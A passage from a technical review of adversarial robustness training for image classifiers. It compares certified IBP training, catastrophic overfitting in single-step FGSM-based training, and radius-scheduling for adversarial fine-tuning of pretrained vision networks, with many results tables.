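| No batch normalization | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalization after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalization after every layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| Also with the new initialization | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| Initialization and width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| Initialization and balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| Both penalties, Xavier initialization | 69.29% | 66.34% |
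| All changes | 68.81% | 65.58% |

On the longer schedule, batch normalization accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained. Nearly all of that comes from normalizing one fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs and a growth factor of 45. This fits the exploding-intervals explanation well. The other changes also depend on batch normalization. Without it, a network with the new initialization and both penalties had a verified error of 69.91%, no better than plain IBP.

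The new initialization does not help on its own. It raises verified error by 0.6 points on the longer schedule, and on the shorter one the difference is within the spread between runs. Shi and colleagues suggest that such small weights also weaken the signal from clean images, which hurts while the radius is small and training is close to clean training. The initialization's effect on the intervals is also brief. The logarithm of their growth through the network was 11.6 with the new initialization and 16.3 without it in the first epoch, but 11.2 and 11.9 by the fourth. Combined with the penalties, however, the initialization lowers verified error by 0.8 points on the longer schedule.

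The longer schedule gives a verified error 3.2 points lower than the shorter one with all changes, and 2.9 points lower with batch normalization alone, so a long schedule still helps even with all the changes. The longer schedule has both a longer ramp and more epochs at the full radius, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the ramp.

Shi and colleagues compared ramps of 10 and 20 epochs on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, keeping total training at 80 epochs. For the seven-layer network with all their changes to IBP, verified error was 82.45% with the shorter ramp and 82.36% with the longer one. Plain IBP's verified error also changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the radius was only 1/255, and ramp length is likely to matter more at larger radii.

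### What the convergence theory assumes

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that IBP training can reach zero verified error on the training images with high probability. The proof assumes that:

- the network has two layers and two classes, and only the first layer learns;
- the hidden layer is very wide;
- training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps;
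- no two training images can become multiples of each other under attack;
- the radius is fixed and very small.

The last condition is the most restrictive. For n training images with d pixels each, the proof needs a radius below a constant times

$$\frac{\delta^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}\,n^4},$$

along with a second limit. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and λ₀ measures how distinct the training images look to the untrained network. (The theorem as printed has n³, but the inequality in its proof gives n⁴.) For two MNIST digits, with 784 pixels and about 11,000 images, the denominator is above 10²³. No radius of practical interest comes close to satisfying this.

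For ordinary training, a wide enough network always satisfies the theorem, but with IBP no width is enough once the radius exceeds the limit. Experiments also suggest that training fails beyond the limit, although the theorem does not prove this, since the limit may come from the method of proof. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell 2s from 5s at a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.04, the training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger radii it was close to 50%, the level of random guessing.

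Convolutional networks trained with a ramp reach ten times that radius on all ten digits. The architectures differ too much to attribute the gap to the ramp alone, but the MNIST runs that Gowal and colleagues did without a radius schedule suggest that the ramp accounts for much of it. The theory covers only a fixed radius, so it cannot explain the benefit, and Wang and colleagues leave radius schedules to future work.

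### Certified and attack-based training at large radii

Certified training performs better relative to attack-based training as the radius grows. The table lists the verified accuracy (100% minus verified error) of Shi and colleagues' seven-layer network alongside attack-based results from earlier sections.

| Test | Certified: clean | Certified: verified | Attack-based: clean | Attack-based: under attack |
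|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.3% | 34.4% | 82.5% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 36.7% | 24.5% | 64.9% | 26.7% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 97.7% | 89.0% | 98.9% | 87.3% |

The attack-based figures come from Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 without a ramp, Addepalli and colleagues' fixed-radius PGD training, and the network in *MMA Training* with a ramp to 0.45. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training is clearly worse. At 16/255, the certified network's guaranteed accuracy is within about two points of the adversarially trained network's accuracy against a strong attack, but its clean accuracy is 28 points lower. On MNIST at 0.4, the certified network has the higher robust accuracy, even though its figure is a guaranteed minimum.

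The networks and training budgets differ, so small gaps mean little, but the trend agrees with De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The MNIST figure also strengthens the conclusion that MNIST networks can be robust at 0.4, because a proof rules out the gradient masking that made several earlier results at that radius doubtful.

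## Single-step training at large radii

Single-step training saves computation by attacking each image with a single gradient step. This can badly understate the damage an attacker could do, whereas the bounds used in certified training can overstate it. At large radii, networks often learn to resist the one-step attack while losing all robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

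### One gradient per attack

The usual one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

Single-step training needs two gradient computations per weight update, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. The supplementary material for *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 67 minutes with a one-step attack and 370 with PGD, which is about the same ratio.

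FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear throughout the radius, but real losses are curved. Suppose that a step of s/255 in the FGSM direction changes an image's loss by 0.4s − 0.05s². A step of 4/255 raises the loss by 0.8, while the full step of 8/255 overshoots the peak and returns the loss to its original value. The network would look robust to FGSM at 8/255 on this image, although a harmful perturbation lies halfway along the same line. PGD can find that perturbation because it takes smaller steps.

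### How the collapse unfolds

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

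They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the radius. A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, as they would for a linear loss. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at one point then gave little information about the loss elsewhere within the radius.

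After catastrophic overfitting, training loss is low and clean accuracy is high, but robust accuracy is below chance. Someone watching only the training loss would see an improvement, whereas in a stalled run the loss never falls. Detecting catastrophic overfitting requires a multi-step attack.

One sign is that the attack stops raising the loss. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones during single-step training on MNIST. The ratio rose at first and then fell rapidly. A ratio below 1 means that the attack is making images easier to classify.

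The resulting network can be robust to a large step and vulnerable to a smaller one. In *SORA*, a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 classified 91.3% of images correctly after a single step of 5/255, but only 38.2% after a step of 3/255 and 58.1% after a step of 9/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at every radius tested. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" and attributes it to training on perturbations that vary too little in size and direction.

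The collapse can occur even in a shallow network with few weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a radius of 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

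### Why a larger radius makes it worse

Doubling the radius doubles the increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts, but roughly quadruples the error from curvature. The same network can therefore be close enough to linear for FGSM to work at 4/255 but far from linear at 16/255.

A common variant, FGSM-RS, starts from a random point within the radius, takes a step of 1.25ε and clips the result back to the radius. Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed it in 2020 to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of these attacks and tested each network at its training radius, using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

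| Training attack | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 57.4% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

The random start moves the point of failure only slightly. A second gradient step helps more but is not enough at 16/255, where the large spread between runs suggests that about one run in three avoided failure.

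Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for FGSM-RS in 15-epoch runs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Robust accuracy was 43.7% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255. Longer training is also riskier. In their 110-epoch runs, which used a different learning-rate schedule, FGSM-RS ended with 83.8% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy even at 8/255.

Step size may matter more than the radius. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FGSM-RS collapsed at radii of both 8/255 and 16/255 when the step was longer than 8/255.

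Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness but leaves the network undertrained. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.2% robust accuracy from FGSM-RS with early stopping, compared with 30.7% from ten-step PGD.

### Noise, alignment and step size

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start in FGSM-RS helps only because clipping makes the average perturbation smaller. At a radius of 8/255, the typical perturbation is about 7/255 per pixel. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well, with 45.4% robust accuracy compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS, both with early stopping.

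GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the loss, which keeps the loss close to linear so that a single gradient remains informative. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, it prevented collapse even at radii of 24/255 and 32/255. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM.

De Jorge and colleagues propose N-FGSM, which adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step of size ε, and does not clip the result back to the radius. A pixel can therefore move by up to 3ε. At ε = 16/255, N-FGSM reached 27.7% robust accuracy with a third of the computation of GradAlign, which reached 26.6%. Under AutoAttack, the figures fell to 19.0% for N-FGSM and 18.4% for GradAlign.

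This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small perturbations prevent collapse. The average squared size of an N-FGSM perturbation is 2.33 times that of an FGSM perturbation, compared with 0.79 times for FGSM-RS. Noise seems to help in a way that shrinking the attack does not, and de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around test images stayed smooth. But the amount of noise has to match the step size. At ε = 8/255, with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

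Other methods adapt the step size to the network's current state. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) proposes ATAS, which takes smaller steps on images with large gradients. In experiments with an earlier method at radius 12/255, training collapsed on images with large gradients but not on images with small ones.

SORA estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. If r is the slope of the loss after a step of size α, divided by the slope before it, a quadratic loss peaks at

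$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

In the example above, the slope changes from 0.4 to −0.4 over a step of 8/255, so r = −1 and the formula gives the correct peak of 4/255. Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA replaces the numerator with a small constant, averages r over recent batches, caps α* at 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

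On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, α* stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive part was mostly inactive and most of the benefit probably came from the random step sizes. The adaptive part mattered much more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, where removing it lowered robust accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%.

*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) avoids collapse at training radii from 8/255 to 20/255 by confining the weight updates to a subspace instead of changing the attack.

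### Which methods collapse at 16/255

*SORA* compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD. MultiGrad computes gradients at three random points and changes only the pixels where all three agree on the direction.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
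| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 43.3% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

MultiGrad collapses completely at 16/255, and ATAS loses most of its robustness from 12/255 upward. N-FGSM and SORA show neither failure at any radius. At 16/255, SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy is 2.1 points lower.

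These results depend on the settings. *SORA* uses the hyperparameters that the ATAS paper recommends for CIFAR-10 and does not tune them for each radius. Zhao and colleagues quote a much better result for ATAS at 16/255 from the original paper, 21.1% under AutoAttack, but could not match it.

GradAlign is similarly sensitive. It ended with zero robust accuracy at 16/255 in the 110-epoch runs of Zhao and colleagues. De Jorge and colleagues had to triple its penalty weight to prevent collapse in long runs at 8/255.

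N-FGSM has limits too. De Jorge and colleagues trained it at 24/255, a radius at which some multi-step runs end in a constant classifier, and it reached 40.2% clean and 15.3% robust accuracy. But they needed twice the usual noise for a wider network at 16/255, and De Palma and colleagues report that N-FGSM also suffers catastrophic overfitting at larger radii. On PathMNIST, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.9% at 8/255, compared with 35.5% for SORA. Halving its step size largely fixed the problem on PathMNIST but lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points.

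### Would a growing radius prevent the collapse?

None of these comparisons is between a growing radius and a fixed one, so they do not show whether a ramp-up prevents catastrophic overfitting or only postpones it. The indirect evidence suggests that a ramp-up only postpones it.

A ramp-up shrinks attacks at the start of training, when single-step attacks already work well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at any radius in very wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights. In their FGSM run at 8/255, the collapse came long after a five- or ten-epoch ramp-up would have ended.

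Collapse comes sooner at larger radii, so a ramp-up could at least delay it. In a 30-epoch run by Zhao and colleagues with a fixed radius of 16/255, FGSM-RS collapsed in epoch 8. If the radius instead grew linearly from 0 to 16/255 over the first 15 epochs, it would pass 9/255, roughly the limit for FGSM-RS in short runs, during the ninth epoch. The network could still collapse in the more than 20 epochs that remained.

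A ramp-up also doesn't provide the variety of attack sizes that *SORA* recommends, because the sizes vary over the whole run but hardly at all within the short time a collapse takes. In one FGSM run, *SORA* shows gradients beginning to diverge only about 50 weight updates before PGD and FGSM accuracy visibly separate. Over 50 updates, the 15-epoch ramp-up would raise the radius by only about 0.14/255.

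Starting from a network that is robust at a smaller radius might still help, because its loss may be smoother. But when Shaeiri and colleagues retrained a robust MNIST network at a radius of 0.5, it learned to defeat even a coarse multi-step attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues used a ramp-up to train vision transformers, mostly with one-step attacks, which comes closer to testing whether a ramp-up prevents catastrophic overfitting. But their radius was 4/255, and at that radius Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no catastrophic overfitting on ImageNet even with plain FGSM, so there was probably none to prevent.

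To test whether a ramp-up prevents collapse or only delays it, an experiment would have to keep training at the full radius for a long time after the ramp-up. Otherwise, a scheduled run might avoid collapse only because it ended too early. Comparing runs with the same number of epochs at the target radius, and measuring PGD accuracy after each epoch, would distinguish the two outcomes.

### Constant classifiers on SVHN

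Single-step training can also produce a nearly constant classifier, a failure that ramp-ups are known to help with. This happened in some runs at radii of 6/255 and above when de Jorge and colleagues trained a WideResNet with GradAlign on SVHN, the house-number dataset. They distinguish this from catastrophic overfitting because the network seemed to underfit.

| Radius | Clean accuracy, average and spread | Robust accuracy |
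|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 93.9% ± 0.5 | 67.3% |
| 6/255 | 68.4% ± 34.5 | 39.5% |
| 8/255 | 42.6% ± 32.7 | 24.7% |
| 10/255 | 19.3% ± 0.2 | 17.6% |
| 12/255 | 19.5% ± 0.1 | 18.1% |

Each radius was run three times. The averages and spreads are consistent with one run stuck near 19.59%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, at 6/255, two at 8/255 and all three at the larger radii. De Jorge and colleagues tried a stronger penalty and a smaller attack step, but these fixed only some of the runs. They do not report trying to increase the radius during training.

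A short ramp-up is more likely to help here, since the difficulty resembles the stalled training on MNIST. It would not replace noise or a curvature penalty, because a network that gets past the difficult start can still overfit to the one-step attack later.

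## Fine-tuning pretrained networks that are not robust

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights. In practice, people often download a network already trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Almost none of these networks in public repositories are robust. On MNIST, weights from clean training were a poor starting point for a radius of 0.4, and Ngnawé and colleagues found similar trouble when fine-tuning non-robust networks at 4/255 and 8/255. Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, is the three-phase schedule given as a formula at the start of this report.

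### Thirty combinations of network and task

They fine-tuned six networks. Four of them, the transformers ViT and Swin along with ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other two, another ViT and another ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions.

There were five new tasks:

- Caltech, with 257 classes of varied objects;
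- CUB, with 200 bird species;
- Dogs, with 120 breeds;
- Cars, with 196 models;
- Aircraft, with 100 variants.

Each run replaced the network's final layer with a randomly initialized one, then trained all the weights for 50 epochs against a seven-step AutoPGD attack. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy below is measured under ten-step AutoPGD at the target radius. Swin was also tested on Aircraft and Cars with AutoAttack, which lowered the robust accuracy of the scheduled networks by at most 1.2 points, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain those results.

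### A late start

Ngnawé and colleagues use the term "suboptimal transfer" for cases where adversarial fine-tuning gives much lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning of the same network. They measured it for ViT and Swin at fixed radii from 1/255 to 9/255. Even a radius of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and a radius of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%.

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed radius of 4/255, the rise is delayed until around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. This delay, measured as the time until clean accuracy passes 5%, has a correlation above 0.9 with the severity of suboptimal transfer.

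That correlation is limited evidence that the delay lowers final accuracy. A run that never passes 5% has, by definition, the longest possible delay and a very low final accuracy. A larger radius could also cause both the delay and the low accuracy, without one leading to the other.

Still, a late start probably does some harm, because the learning rate follows a cosine curve and falls to little more than a third of its peak by epoch 30. A run that starts learning then has few epochs left and makes small weight updates. Training the delayed runs for longer would show whether they only needed more epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

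### Choosing the schedule

They based both switching points on earlier measurements. For Swin on Aircraft, the worst case, held-out accuracy reached 90% of its final value at epoch 11, so they ended the clean phase at T₁ = 12. Fixed-radius runs began to learn around epoch 37 on average, so they ended the ramp-up at T₂ = 37, keeping the radius below its target until then. They used these values for every network, task and target radius in the main experiments.

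The next table gives the results for Swin. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Task | Fixed at 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Fixed at 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 4.2% / 2.7% | 69.2% / 22.4% |
| Cars | 60.2% / 29.7% | 84.7% / 43.2% | 13.2% / 5.6% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Caltech | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% | 68.9% / 38.1% | 80.3% / 38.7% |
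| CUB | 72.3% / 41.9% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 45.9% / 13.6% | 74.8% / 21.1% |
| Dogs | 61.9% / 26.9% | 72.7% / 24.3% | 46.1% / 11.1% | 60.5% / 8.7% |

On Aircraft, fixed-radius training fails at both radii, but the schedule produces a usable network. On Caltech, where fixed-radius training works, the schedule adds 5 to 11 points of clean accuracy and hardly changes robust accuracy. On Dogs, the schedule lowers robust accuracy at both radii.

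Averages over the five tasks show how much the starting network matters:

| Network | Fixed at 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Fixed at 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3% / 16.9% | 71.0% / 22.7% | 15.6% / 5.8% | 63.9% / 11.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3% / 17.0% | 67.8% / 20.1% | 22.9% / 8.8% | 55.6% / 10.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1% / 37.6% | 84.1% / 45.7% | 19.8% / 9.6% | 79.0% / 28.1% |
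| CLIP ViT | 12.7% / 5.7% | 73.8% / 39.1% | 8.6% / 3.1% | 68.6% / 24.9% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1% / 14.4% | 80.7% / 49.1% | 14.0% / 7.4% | 76.4% / 32.2% |

The two CLIP networks are the worst of the six with a fixed radius of 4/255, but CLIP ConvNeXt has the highest robust accuracy of all six with the schedule. Comparing pretrained networks only at a fixed radius would therefore have ruled out the one that does best with the schedule.

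### Where the fixed radius wins

The schedule gave higher clean accuracy than the fixed radius in all 30 combinations of network and task, at both radii. At 4/255, however, the fixed radius gave higher robust accuracy in nine combinations, by up to 5.3 points. These nine are among the 12 that pair the four networks without CLIP pretraining with Caltech, CUB or Dogs. In the other 18 combinations, the schedule gave higher robust accuracy by at least eight points.

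At 8/255, the fixed radius won three combinations, one of them by 0.03 points. (The paper's text credits the schedule with 28 wins out of 30, but its table shows 27.)

Ngnawé and colleagues contrast their results with those of Pang and colleagues, who found no benefit from short ramp-ups for residual networks trained from scratch. But the two studies are compatible, because the schedule's average gain for ResNet-50 at 4/255 comes almost entirely from Aircraft and Cars, where fixed-radius training failed. On Caltech and Dogs, the schedule lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 5.3 and 3.9 points. The main difference is that fine-tuning can fail at a radius where training from scratch usually works.

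The difficulty of the new task also matters. On Imagenette, whose ten classes were already in the pretraining data for Swin and ConvNeXt, fixed-radius training at 4/255 reached 97% to 98% clean accuracy, and the schedule changed robust accuracy by less than half a point.

### How good was the fixed-radius baseline?

Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for fixed-radius training and reused them for the schedule. They selected the settings by clean accuracy, in a 30-minute search that stops weak runs early. If every fixed-radius run stays near chance for the first ten epochs or more, such a search gives little basis for choosing between settings, so the tuning may favor the fixed-radius baseline less than it seems to.

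Two earlier papers, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) and *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), provide a check. Both fine-tuned some of the same kinds of network at a fixed radius of 8/255 and tested them with ten-step PGD.

| Network and task at 8/255 | Fixed, Ngnawé et al. | Schedule, Ngnawé et al. | Fixed, earlier paper | Earlier paper |
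|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech | 53.6% / 26.8% | 67.6% / 23.0% | 64.7% / 39.9% | *TWINS* |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 30.9% / 8.3% | 59.5% / 8.7% | 53.3% / 19.7% | *TWINS* |
| ResNet-50, Dogs | 27.1% / 7.0% | 50.9% / 6.9% | 42.0% / 13.3% | *TWINS* |
| ViT, Caltech | 45.0% / 19.5% | 72.9% / 26.9% | 52.8% / 25.9% | Hua and colleagues |
| Swin, Caltech | 68.9% / 38.1% | 80.3% / 38.7% | 62.7% / 34.8% | Hua and colleagues |
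| CLIP ViT, Caltech | 23.0% / 7.3% | 70.7% / 33.7% | 37.2% / 5.3% | Hua and colleagues |

For ResNet-50, the fixed-radius runs in *TWINS* have much higher robust accuracy than the scheduled runs, but their clean accuracy is 3 to 9 points lower. Part of the gap in robust accuracy has causes other than the schedule. *TWINS* used nearly twice as many training images on Caltech, and it measured robust accuracy with PGD, a weaker test than the AutoPGD used for the scheduled runs. For robustly pretrained networks in *TWINS*, accuracy on these three tasks was 4 to 8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A drop of that size could account for the whole difference on Dogs.

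Neither explanation accounts for the 11-point difference on CUB, where the training sets were nearly the same size. The runs in *TWINS* lasted 60 epochs and used a different optimizer, with settings chosen by grid search, so better tuning may explain the difference. A schedule might also improve with equally good settings, but its advantage over a well-tuned fixed radius remains unproven for ResNet-50.

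The evidence for CLIP is stronger. Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT on Caltech at a fixed radius gave poor results in both groups' experiments, and the schedule raised robust accuracy to 33.7%.

### Separating the clean phase from the ramp-up

Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for Swin on Cars. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Schedule | T₁ | T₂ | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
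|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 0 | 0 | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| Clean phase, then a jump | 5 | 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| Clean phase, then a jump | 12 | 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Ramp-up only | 0 | 12 | 67.7% / 40.2% | 36.2% / 10.5% |
| Ramp-up only | 0 | 30 | 78.4% / 44.7% | 63.3% / 21.8% |
| Ramp-up over the whole run | 0 | 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% | 75.4% / 19.9% |
| Both phases | 5 | 12 | 78.4% / 48.2% | 68.0% / 24.2% |
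| Both phases | 5 | 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
| Both phases | 12 | 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| Both phases, standard setting | 12 | 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Both phases | 25 | 37 | 84.0% / 39.5% | 78.4% / 21.0% |
| Both phases, no time at the target | 12 | 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |

A clean phase does not prepare the network for a sudden jump to the full radius. When the radius jumped after 12 clean epochs, accuracy fell back to its starting level and never recovered. This agrees with the failed start from clean weights on MNIST. With an 18-epoch ramp-up after the same clean phase, the network reached 83.0% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy at 4/255.

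A ramp-up with no clean phase works better than a fixed radius at both target radii, but at 8/255 the ramp-up has to be long. When the ramp-up to 8/255 ends at epoch 12, training on clean examples for the first five epochs raises robust accuracy from 10.5% to 24.2%, even though the radius then increases faster.

Extending the clean phase from 12 to 25 epochs, with the ramp-up still ending at epoch 37, lowers robust accuracy by 3.7 points at 4/255 and 2.5 points at 8/255, and barely changes clean accuracy. Both schedules train for the same time at the full radius, so the drop in robust accuracy comes from the longer clean phase or the steeper ramp-up after it.

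Ending the ramp-up at epoch 30 instead of the standard 37 gains three to four points of robust accuracy with little or no loss of clean accuracy, so the main results may understate how much a schedule can help. However, this ablation covers only one network on one task, and results seem to vary between runs. For the fixed radius at 8/255, the paper reports 13.2% clean accuracy in its main results and 6.5% in the ablation.

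### Random radii and an automatic start

Another experiment drew a new radius at random between zero and the target for each epoch. The table shows results for a target of 4/255.

| Network and task | Fixed radius | Random radius | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Caltech | 80.0% / 57.2% | 83.5% / 55.5% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| Swin, Aircraft | 7.7% / 4.8% | 30.1% / 7.9% | 73.8% / 32.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 2.8% / 1.6% | 8.1% / 3.9% | 90.9% / 74.1% |

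Random radii and the schedule both average half the target radius. Over the schedule's 50 epochs, the clean phase contributes nothing, the ramp-up contributes the equivalent of 12 epochs at the full radius, and the final phase contributes 13, for a total of 25. The schedule's large advantage over random radii on Aircraft and Cars therefore cannot come from weaker attacks on average, so the order of the radii matters. Weaker average attacks remained a possible explanation for the gains that Addepalli and colleagues found when training from scratch.

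Ngnawé and colleagues also tried starting the ramp-up automatically. Training uses clean examples until held-out accuracy has changed by no more than 2% for five epochs, and the radius then grows until the end of the run. This avoids choosing T₁ in advance and still prevents the failures on Aircraft. But robust accuracy was 2.2 to 7.4 points lower than with the standard schedule in all 12 comparisons, probably because the automatic version spends no time at the full radius. Omitting that phase also lowered robust accuracy in the ablation on Cars.

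### Expected robustness

To compare networks that trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues propose a measure called expected robustness. If A(ε) is the accuracy under attack at radius ε, and ε* is the target, it is the average

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{*}}\int_0^{\varepsilon^{*}}A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

They estimate it by testing at every multiple of 1/255 and joining the results with straight lines. Here is an invented example with a target of 4/255:

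| Radius | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 1/255 | 70% | 55% |
| 2/255 | 58% | 50% |
| 3/255 | 44% | 45% |
| 4/255 | 30% | 40% |

The two end values count half, so Network A scores (40 + 70 + 58 + 44 + 15)/4 = 56.75% and Network B scores (30 + 55 + 50 + 45 + 20)/4 = 50%. Network A scores almost seven points higher even though it is ten points weaker at the target radius, because that radius has only one eighth of the total weight. With a target of 8/255, that weight falls to one sixteenth.

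In the paper's results, the schedule likewise lowered ConvNeXt's robust accuracy on Dogs at 4/255 from 31.6% to 26.3% but raised its expected robustness from 50.6% to 53.2%. In all nine combinations where the fixed radius gave higher robust accuracy at 4/255, the schedule gave higher expected robustness. The paper's statement that the schedule "consistently improves expected robustness" is true of its main results, but it does not mean that robust accuracy consistently improves at the target radius.

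Ngnawé and colleagues defend the measure as more realistic, since some inputs will arrive unaltered and others with perturbations of various sizes. This fairly describes a system that is rarely attacked. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 4/255 has no reason to pick a smaller radius at random, so only accuracy at the target radius matters against such an attacker. The weights can be adjusted to give clean accuracy, with all the weight on radius zero, or ordinary robust accuracy, with all of it on the target. Anyone using the measure should therefore choose weights that suit the expected attacks, and also report accuracy at the target.

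### Two minima or one slow start

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the schedule leads to a different local minimum of the adversarial loss. They followed the losses of Swin on Cars at 4/255:

- Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the clean loss and raised the adversarial loss.
- For about 20 epochs, fixed-radius training barely lowered the adversarial loss, and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it.
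- The schedule first lowered the clean loss, as ordinary fine-tuning did, and then lowered the adversarial loss while the clean loss rose only slightly.

Around epoch 37, the scheduled and fixed-radius runs had similar adversarial losses, but the scheduled run had a much lower clean loss. On this account, the clean phase brings the weights near a minimum that is good for both losses, while fixed-radius training reaches one that is good only for the adversarial loss.

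For support, Ngnawé and colleagues cite *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023), which reports that the clean and adversarial parts of the loss pull the weights in very different directions during fine-tuning. But Xu and colleagues measured this in robustly pretrained ResNets, with a loss like that of TRADES. Ngnawé and colleagues write that their own experiments appear to confirm such a conflict for non-robust networks, but they infer this from loss curves rather than from a comparison of gradients.

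The curves also fit a simpler explanation. Fixed-radius training may spend its first 20 epochs close to a constant classifier, like the stalled runs on MNIST, and then have too little time to reach a minimum. When the clean and adversarial losses are almost equal, the attack has almost no effect, so the output can hardly depend on the image. Plotting the loss along a line between the two final networks, as Shaeiri and colleagues did for MNIST, would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would restarting the fixed-radius run with a higher learning rate.

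### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

*TWINS* calls robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". The claim rests on fixed-radius fine-tuning of ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three starting points:

| Starting weights | Caltech | CUB | Dogs |
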